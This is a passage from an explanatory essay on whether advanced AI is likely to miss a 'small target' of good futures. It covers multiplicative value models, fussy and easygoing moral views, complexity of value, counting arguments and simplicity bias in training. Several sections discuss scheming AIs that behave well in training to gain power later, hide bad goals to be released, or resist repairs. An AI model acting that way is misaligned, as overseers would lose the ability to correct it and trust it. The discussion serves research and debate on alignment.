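With five factors, the bracket is 1 + 0.69315 + 0.24023 + 0.05550 + 0.00962 = 1.99850. Half of that is 0.99925, and subtracting it from 1 gives a chance of 0.00075, or about 0.08%.

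| Number of factors | Average factor | Expected value | Chance that the product exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 15% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.08% |

The last column gives the chance that the product exceeds 0.5, which is not quite the chance of a mostly-great future. A mostly-great future needs more than half the value of the best feasible future, which in this model scores well below 1. With five factors, Moorhouse and MacAskill put the best feasible score at about 0.48, using the 99.9th percentile. About 1.5% of futures exceed half of that, or 0.24. At the 99.99th percentile, which their definition uses, the best feasible score is about 0.64, and about 0.6% of futures exceed half of it. Mostly-great futures are therefore about 8 to 20 times as common as the table might suggest, but still rare.

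### Adding instead of multiplying

These results depend heavily on multiplying the factors. If the value of a future is instead the average of the same five factors, the expected value is 0.5 and the best feasible future scores about 0.92. About 62% of futures then score more than half as much as the best feasible one, compared with 0.6% when the factors are multiplied.

Yudkowsky's third mind is a good argument for multiplying by at least one factor, experience, because if nobody experiences anything, it is hard to see what good the discoveries do. Diversity seems less essential. A world of happy people who all loved the same opera would be missing something, but would hardly be as bad as an empty one. If experience multiplied the average of the other four factors, the expected value would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which is eight times the figure when all five factors are multiplied.

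Moorhouse and MacAskill support their model by comparing it to individual lives. They suggest that someone with money, friends and interesting work but severe chronic pain might have a level of wellbeing much closer to an average person's than to that of the most fortunate. That is plausible, but under strict multiplication, a health score of 0.3 would give her life a score of 0.3 even if everything else were perfect. By the gamble test, she ought to exchange that life for a 31% chance of a perfect one and a 69% chance of death, which many people in her position would surely refuse to do.

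The number of factors also depends partly on how they are described. If we split freedom into freedom of speech and freedom of movement, and score both in the same way, we have six factors instead of five, and the expected value of the future halves even though nothing about the future has changed. Thorstad's Dreamland example shows a similar weakness in arguments that count an AI's possible goals.

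There is also no particular reason to think that each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If five factors were instead spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the expected value of their product would be 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The factors may not be independent, either, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also treat animals well. With the original range of 0 to 1, in the extreme case where all five factors always have the same score, the expected value rises from 1/32 to 1/6 and the chance that the product exceeds 0.5 rises from 0.08% to about 13%. The model shows how fast losses can compound, but it can't establish how much of the future's value people should expect to lose.

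### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument doesn't depend on the toy model. They call a moral view "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range of futures as close to the best, and "easygoing" if it counts a wide range. As a rough threshold, they suggest calling a view fussy if mostly-great futures, by its standards, have less than a 1% chance, assuming humanity survives and nobody tries harder than today to bring about the best outcomes. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

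On some views, value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, in which case an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Even a society that settled all the galaxies might miss most of the possible value, because the best ways of using resources might be far better than nearly all the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though they doubt that he meant it literally. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.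 Both are thin evidence about what minds in other galaxies could enjoy, but on these views the size of the universe is enough to make near-best outcomes rare.

Someone who finds that absurd may prefer a view with a ceiling, on which more of a good thing eventually adds almost no value. But a ceiling on the value of the whole universe makes little practical difference. The universe is so large, and may contain so many alien civilisations, that humanity could change its total value only slightly. Over such a small range, value rises almost in a straight line, so each additional galaxy adds about as much as the one before. A view is easygoing only if it sets a fairly low ceiling on the difference that humanity makes.

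Even that isn't sufficient, because the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose that *g* units of good are worth 1 − 2^(−g). The first unit is then worth 0.5, the second adds 0.25, and the total never quite reaches 1. Suppose also that bad things follow the same curve in the negative direction. A view can apply the curve to the good and the bad separately and then subtract, or it can subtract first and apply the curve to what remains:

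| Outcome | Good and bad separately | Good and bad jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of good, 1 of bad | 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499 | 1 − 2^(−9) ≈ 0.998 |
| 5 units of good, none of bad | 0.969 | 0.969 |

A separate view prefers the smaller, flawless outcome, and a joint view prefers the larger one.

Now suppose one unit is a common-sense utopia around a single star, and a civilisation has spread to all 10²² stars within reach. Life is splendid around all but one of them, and life around the last is as bad as a common-sense utopia is good. On the separate view, the good is worth very nearly 1 and the bad star subtracts 0.5. The total is just under 0.5, so one bad star in 10²² is enough to keep the future from being mostly great. The same share of the world's wealth, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, would be about four-millionths of a cent. If bad things count for more than good ones, or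 their value has no lower limit, an even smaller share would be enough.

A joint view avoids this result, because one bad star barely affects the balance. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a joint view is probably easygoing, but find it implausible for other reasons. Suppose a million galaxies of misery cancel out many more galaxies of happiness, so that the whole future is no better than extinction. On a joint view, adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make that future mostly great. And if there is no limit to how bad things can get, a small risk of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, so the view might favour human extinction.

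These problems are serious, but fussy views have serious problems too. If value grows in proportion to resources, a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction is much better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this can seem fanatical. Someone who finds this conclusion harder to accept than the one about the million galaxies can reasonably keep an easygoing view.

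It isn't obvious how to proceed if one is unsure which view is right. In one of their examples, someone gives equal weight to three views. A common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the view without a ceiling and 0.8 on each of the two that have one:

(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.53

By this calculation, the common-sense utopia is mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the method because it assumes the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. They prefer methods that give more influence to the view that sets no ceiling on value, though they call such comparisons "very thorny" and avoid strong conclusions.

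### Short of the best

A future can fall far short of the best and still be good. Moorhouse makes this point himself in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online exchange with readers in April 2026. He worries that describing a future as a tiny fraction as good as the best possible one makes it sound barren. A common-sense utopia might score close to zero on that scale, but its joy, freedom and discovery would be real, and there could be far more of them than in all of history so far.

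So Yudkowsky and Forethought are warning about different losses. Each of Yudkowsky's three minds produces a future that he considers nearly worthless in itself. A common-sense utopia that stays in one solar system, by contrast, is a marvellous place that leaves a great deal of space unused. If the question is whether an advanced AI would leave people with a life worth living, most of the ways to miss Forethought's island matter little. The range of outcomes that would give people such a life is larger, but it still doesn't include a universe of paperclips.

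A reader in the same thread accepts that the best futures are rare but questions whether to aim for them. He would rather improve society so that it keeps getting better than aim for an ideal future that it will probably never reach. A good future that is reasonably easy to reach might then be a more sensible goal than the best one.

### Where fragility fails

A future that is ideal by one set of values needn't be worthless by a different set. Carlsmith, who has written about fragility at length, allows for several exceptions.

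Some goals are easy to satisfy. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist would be satisfied with a paperclip maximiser's universe, but the maximiser would be far from satisfied with a universe containing one paperclip. Similarly, a machine that got nearly everything it wanted from one small moon might have little reason to take the rest of the solar system. It could still be dangerous if some minor part of its goal had no such limit. For example, Bostrom describes a machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips and endlessly checks that it has them.

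Values that are mainly about avoiding suffering aren't fragile in the usual way either. Someone who cares above all that nobody is in agony could be fairly content with a universe of paperclips, staples or bare rock, because these things can't suffer, provided that nobody suffered while the machine was making it. Most people also want good things to exist, so this is little comfort to them.

A third exception is an agent that cares to some extent about what others want, though much depends on the form this takes. Suppose a machine values each galaxy of paperclips at 1 and each galaxy of flourishing people at 0.01. It will still use every galaxy for paperclips, even though it cares about people. If it cares instead that the people who already exist can go on living as they like, it can achieve that with one planet and lose almost no paperclips. Such a future would still waste practically everything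 on a fussy view, but it might be mostly great on an easygoing one. The machine would also have to understand what people want, since it could be devoted to them and still make them miserable by giving them the wrong things.

Finally, the argument from extremal Goodhart depends on extreme optimisation. Someone in the forest who chooses food by its sweetness eats quite well. Similarly, a machine with a slightly mistaken idea of human welfare might do a lot of good as long as it chose among ordinary options, such as which hospital to build. But weaker optimisation helps only if the mistake is slight. A machine that aims only to make paperclips produces nothing that people value for its own sake, even if it optimises weakly.

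None of these exceptions makes the best futures common, but rare things can still be easy to produce on purpose. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal result in a machine that can fly. There are still many aircraft because engineers set out to build them.

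## Whether an AI is likely to miss a small target

A small target is easy to hit if somebody aims well, as aircraft engineers do when they find one of the few arrangements of parts that can fly. So even if few possible outcomes are good, an AI's chance of producing one depends on its goal, which depends on how people make the AI. The argument that an AI will probably miss starts with how much information a good goal contains.

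### The length of a good goal

The complexity-of-value thesis is that nobody can compress what people care about into a short rule. The online reference entry *Complexity of value* illustrates it with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including health, truth, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Reducing the list to happiness would leave out freedom, even though more freedom often makes people happier. A powerful machine that pursued only happiness could ignore freedom and set every brain to maximum bliss.

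In the entry's thought experiment, an engineer explains "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes to fill the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After a correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after a second correction, a person living in a simulation. Each correction gives the AI a fact it couldn't have worked out from the earlier corrections.

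One way to turn a goal's length into a probability is to weight goals as AIXI weights explanations, giving a goal that takes *n* bits to state a weight of about 2^(−n). Suppose worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits) to state and a cruder goal takes 100 bytes (800 bits). The cruder goal's weight is then larger by a factor of 2^7200, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

Human values may have a shorter description that nobody has found. For a random string this is very unlikely. There are 2^8000 strings of 1,000 bytes and only 2^7920 of 990 bytes, so at most one 1,000-byte string in 2^80 could have a 990-byte description. But evolution produced human values, so they aren't a random string. According to the entry, a fairly simple program might find them by re-running whole evolutionary histories, though this would take an unrealistic amount of computing power and create and discard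 billions of thinking species.

The length also depends on what the machine already knows. Explaining chess to a beginner takes a page, but a player can be invited to a game with one word. Similarly, a language model with a descriptive grasp of morality may need few extra bits to represent "what people call good". The thesis also doesn't rule out giving an AI the goal of learning what people value, so it is a strong argument against writing the goal by hand but a weaker one against training.

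According to the entry, training poses a separate difficulty, because learning to handle some moral problems may not prepare an AI for others. Natural selection shaped human brains to find fruit and notice plots, and those brains later discovered general relativity, because much the same reasoning works on all three. If morality has no such common core, an AI could learn to handle three kinds of moral problem and fail on a fourth. Today's language models can answer many moral questions that nobody has written about, which is evidence against an extreme version of this claim. So far, though, people could have answered most of those questions themselves.

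### Counting goals

Some people argue, without considering how training shapes an AI's goals, that far more possible goals are bad for humanity than good for it, so we should expect a bad one unless we have a special reason not to. Carlsmith discusses a version of this argument about schemers, AIs that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. On this version, almost any long-term goal could lead an AI to scheme, whereas an AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high rewards.

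In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reply with a parody of the counting argument. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of rules that fit all 992 examples has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these rules get almost every other sum wrong. Judging by that count, the network should have failed on almost all new sums, but it learned to add.

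A network can memorize its training examples and learn nothing else. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to be almost perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5% of new cases right, even though these bad ones were close by in the space of possible networks.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a straight line is drawn across the circle at random. What is the chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle?

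- It is 1/3 if you pick two random points on the circle and join them.
- It is 1/2 if you pick a random point on a random radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius.
- It is 1/4 if you pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the line.

A "random goal" is just as ambiguous unless we specify the process that produces it. One reader answered that the process hardly matters, because friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of choosing them. He imagined every possible setting of an enormous network and argued that, among the settings that produce a superintelligence, only a tiny fraction would produce a friendly one. The essay's author replied that, among the DNA sequences that could produce something as clever as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet evolution gave legs to mice and many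 other animals.

The reply is partly persuasive. Evolution favoured legs because they helped animals survive, so the comparison is reassuring only if training favours good goals about as reliably.

### What training favours

Defenders of counting say that Belrose and Pope should have counted the possible settings of a network's internal numbers, which training adjusts. Many more of those settings produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so counting them would predict that networks learn to add.

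*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) measured this in small networks that turned seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2^128 possible rules. The researchers set the networks' parameters at random 100 million times and found that the probability of a rule fell roughly as 2^(−K), where *K* is its complexity. The number of rules of complexity *K* grows as 2^K, so the two effects nearly cancel. For example, there are about 1,000 times as many rules of complexity 30 as of complexity 20, but each is about a thousandth as likely.

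They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs. About 18 billion billion rules fit any such set, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The networks did much better than chance when the correct rule was simple, but poorly when it was very complex. The rule the networks found most often was typically simpler than the correct one. That may not matter much for addition, but it could matter a great deal for morality if human values are complex.

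It is unclear how far this result extends. Belrose would be "shocked" if networks' preference for simplicity had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a rule. Mingard's team used a measure based on data compression as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. Carlsmith complains that discussions of the subject often don't make clear what "simplicity" means.

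A simple, wrong solution can even beat a right one that fits the training data better. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain this with a result from the statistics of idealised learners. After *n* examples, the learner favours the solution with the lower score:

score ≈ n × (average error) + λ × ln n

Here λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose an aligned solution has an average error 0.01 lower than a misaligned one, but a λ that is 10 higher. After 1,000 examples, the aligned solution gains 10 points for its better fit and loses 69 for its extra complexity, so the misaligned solution scores better. After 20,000 examples, the aligned solution gains 200 points and loses 99, so it scores better.

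If both solutions fit the training data equally well, the first term is the same for both, and the simpler one remains favored however many similar examples the engineers add. To change that, they need examples on which the two solutions behave differently. The program that learned to run to the right instead of fetching a coin had this problem, because the coin was always on the right. A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay points out that researchers fixed it by moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training episodes. The program then learned to fetch the coin, even though some bizarre rule could also have fitted those episodes.

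Another reader doubts that this would work on a machine that understood its own training. Such a machine could fetch the coin every time to be released, whatever its goal was, so no example would reveal it. This is a serious problem if the machine already has a bad goal and the skill to hide it. But a network starts training with neither, and it might acquire a good goal before it learns to deceive. The same reader accepts that counting provides negligible evidence of doom if this kind of scheming isn't a real possibility.

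Belrose and Pope put the chance that future AIs will spontaneously scheme at perhaps 0.1% or less. An estimate that low is hard to justify from the parody, which defeats one argument for scheming but gives little reason to think that scheming won't happen. They also argue briefly that networks are poorly suited to scheming, for example because a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle clues.

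### Getting many features right

Suppose a good goal has 10 independent yes-or-no features, such as whether experience matters and whether promises do. A random choice gets all 10 right once in 1,024 tries. Training does better, but how much better depends on its accuracy and on the number of features:

| Chance of getting each feature right | All 10 right | All 100 right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random choice) | 0.1% | about 1 in 10³⁰ |
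| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Aiming at a small target makes hitting it far more likely, as Moorhouse and MacAskill's remark about aircraft suggests. Training that gets each of 100 features right 95% of the time does far better than chance, but it will still nearly always get at least one wrong.

But the errors may not be independent. If training either got all 100 features right or failed completely, 95% accuracy would mean complete success 95% of the time. Some evidence suggests that features are linked. The model that learned to give bad advice about cars also began recommending bank robbery, and a little training on good examples undid similar damage. Links like these increase both the benefit of a correction and the harm from a mistake.

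Engineers may also be able to correct errors before they do much harm. If engineers found and fixed nine errors out of ten, 95% accuracy would become 99.5%, and the chance of getting all 100 features right would be about 61%. This assumes that the machine doesn't hide its mistakes or resist the repairs.

Some errors may also be unimportant. A machine that undervalues chilli peppers, for example, is misaligned but not dangerous. With 95% accuracy, the machine makes five or fewer mistakes in 100 about 62% of the time. Those odds would be tolerable if the future could survive any five mistakes, but value may be fragile, so it matters which mistakes the machine makes. Thorstad accepts that some degree of misalignment in AIs wouldn't be surprising, but argues that a catastrophe requires a much stronger form of it.

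Real values also come in degrees. A machine that gives some weight to avoiding harm to others, but too little, is hard to classify as hitting or missing the target.

Engineers can't test every requirement, so they need success on some to carry over to others. They might train an AI not to deceive patients, customers and voters, and hope that it won't deceive a jury. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends a standard mathematical theory of learning to the question of how many requirements a learner must see before it does well on the rest. Any guarantee depends on how the requirements it has seen relate to those it hasn't. If an unseen requirement is wholly unrelated, such as how to treat digital minds, no amount of training on honesty will teach it to the AI.

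### Whether different minds would reach the same values

A machine that began with slightly wrong values might improve them by reflection. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill say that most people with power are unlikely to converge on the correct moral view and act on it, even with superintelligent advisers. They think this holds whether or not there are moral truths.

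If there are moral truths, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as weird or even alien. If moral beliefs motivate people to act, they may prefer not to learn this view, as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If moral beliefs don't motivate people, they may accept the view and carry on as before.

If there are no moral truths, different minds have no obvious reason to reach the same view. Two people might both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and what sort of brain produces them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such open choices "free parameters." They compare people today to two walkers who have each gone 10 metres from the same spot and are still close together. If the walkers keep going for 100 miles, a small difference in direction could leave them far apart.

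They consider three possibilities: almost nobody converges; humans converge with one another, but not with AIs or aliens; or a fair share of humans, AIs and aliens all converge. They find the second the least plausible, although it is a common view. Shared human preferences are too imprecise to pick out one best future, and anything that could do so, such as better arguments for the correct view, might persuade an AI too.

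If they are right, whether the mind in charge is human matters less than people suppose. But their argument is about futures close to the best possible. Two people who would never agree on the best kind of bliss can easily agree not to ruin a town to make ten paperclips, but a paperclip maximiser would not agree to that.

Minds with different values can also trade. People with common-sense values might take the Milky Way and leave all the other galaxies to total utilitarians, which would give both groups nearly everything they want. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be, and arguments like these helped raise his estimate to 5–10%. But if one AI held all the power, it would have little reason to trade. Threats could also undermine trade, for instance if someone vowed to torture animals unless animal lovers met their demands.

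### Applying old concepts to new cases

The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that natural selection can't distinguish a frog that aims at flies from one that aims at little black dots, as long as the dots it meets are flies. Belrose and Pope reply that the difference doesn't matter if the frog behaves well in every situation it is likely to face. A powerful AI, though, could change the world so much that it would face many situations where the target it learned and the intended one were no longer the same.

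In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that advanced AIs will constantly have to apply human concepts to cases unlike any people have faced, and should do so in ways people would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, suspects that there is often no objectively correct way to do this. For example, people who share the same principles may still disagree about using pigs in medical research, and no experiment can prove one side wrong.

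His main example is manipulation. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but it is less clear whether emotional rhetoric is. Suppose an AI can predict that you will approve its plan for a factory if it mentions the jobs first and reject the plan if it mentions the river first. It can't find out which description is fair by asking you, because your answer will depend on how it asks.

Carlsmith expects a superintelligence to know how people would extend their concepts, but he worries more that it won't be disposed to extend them that way. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is optimistic about AI's ability, partly because philosophy doesn't require physical experiments and partly because engineers could presumably copy whatever allows humans to do it. Those are good reasons to expect skill, but they don't address Carlsmith's worry about disposition.

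He doesn't think an AI's concepts must match ours exactly. Two honest people can disagree about white lies, and an AI with a slightly different idea of honesty could still be honest whenever it mattered. An AI that avoids lying is also less likely to end up in strange borderline cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible. And an AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that killing everyone is unacceptable. So a safe AI is a larger target than a perfect one, and engineers could build safe AIs first and get their help with harder questions. The problem of manipulation can't be left for later, though, because researchers would be relying on those AIs' advice from the start.

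### Evidence that would favour each side

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares for predicting that AIs will have alien preferences without offering a theory that data could refute. But much of the wider dispute is testable.

Researchers could train 50 copies of a model on the same moral examples, starting each from different random numbers, and then ask the copies about something very different from those examples, such as whether it is wrong to delete a copy of a mind. If the copies gave answers that careful people endorsed, that would suggest that training can hit the target. If their answers varied widely, that would suggest that the examples fit too many different goals. If the copies agreed with one another but not with people, training probably favours some simpler rule, and the researchers would need examples that ruled it out.

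Researchers could also count how many corrections a model needs. If fixing its attitude to deceiving patients also fixed its attitude to deceiving juries, its values would have fewer independent parts than the complexity-of-value thesis suggests. If correcting each flaw required its own examples and new flaws kept appearing, the thesis would look stronger.

Evidence about scheming would have to come from models capable of scheming without being caught. Finding hidden goals that survived correction in many models would support the argument from counting possible goals. Belrose and Pope's view would gain support if researchers could reliably detect goals they had planted but found no hidden goals in capable models where none had been planted.

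Researchers could test convergence by giving several AIs different starting values and letting them reflect, and perhaps modify themselves, in a secure setting, much as Carlsmith proposes. If the AIs' values diverged, engineers couldn't count on reflection to correct slightly wrong starting values. If the values converged, people would still have to decide whether they could endorse them.
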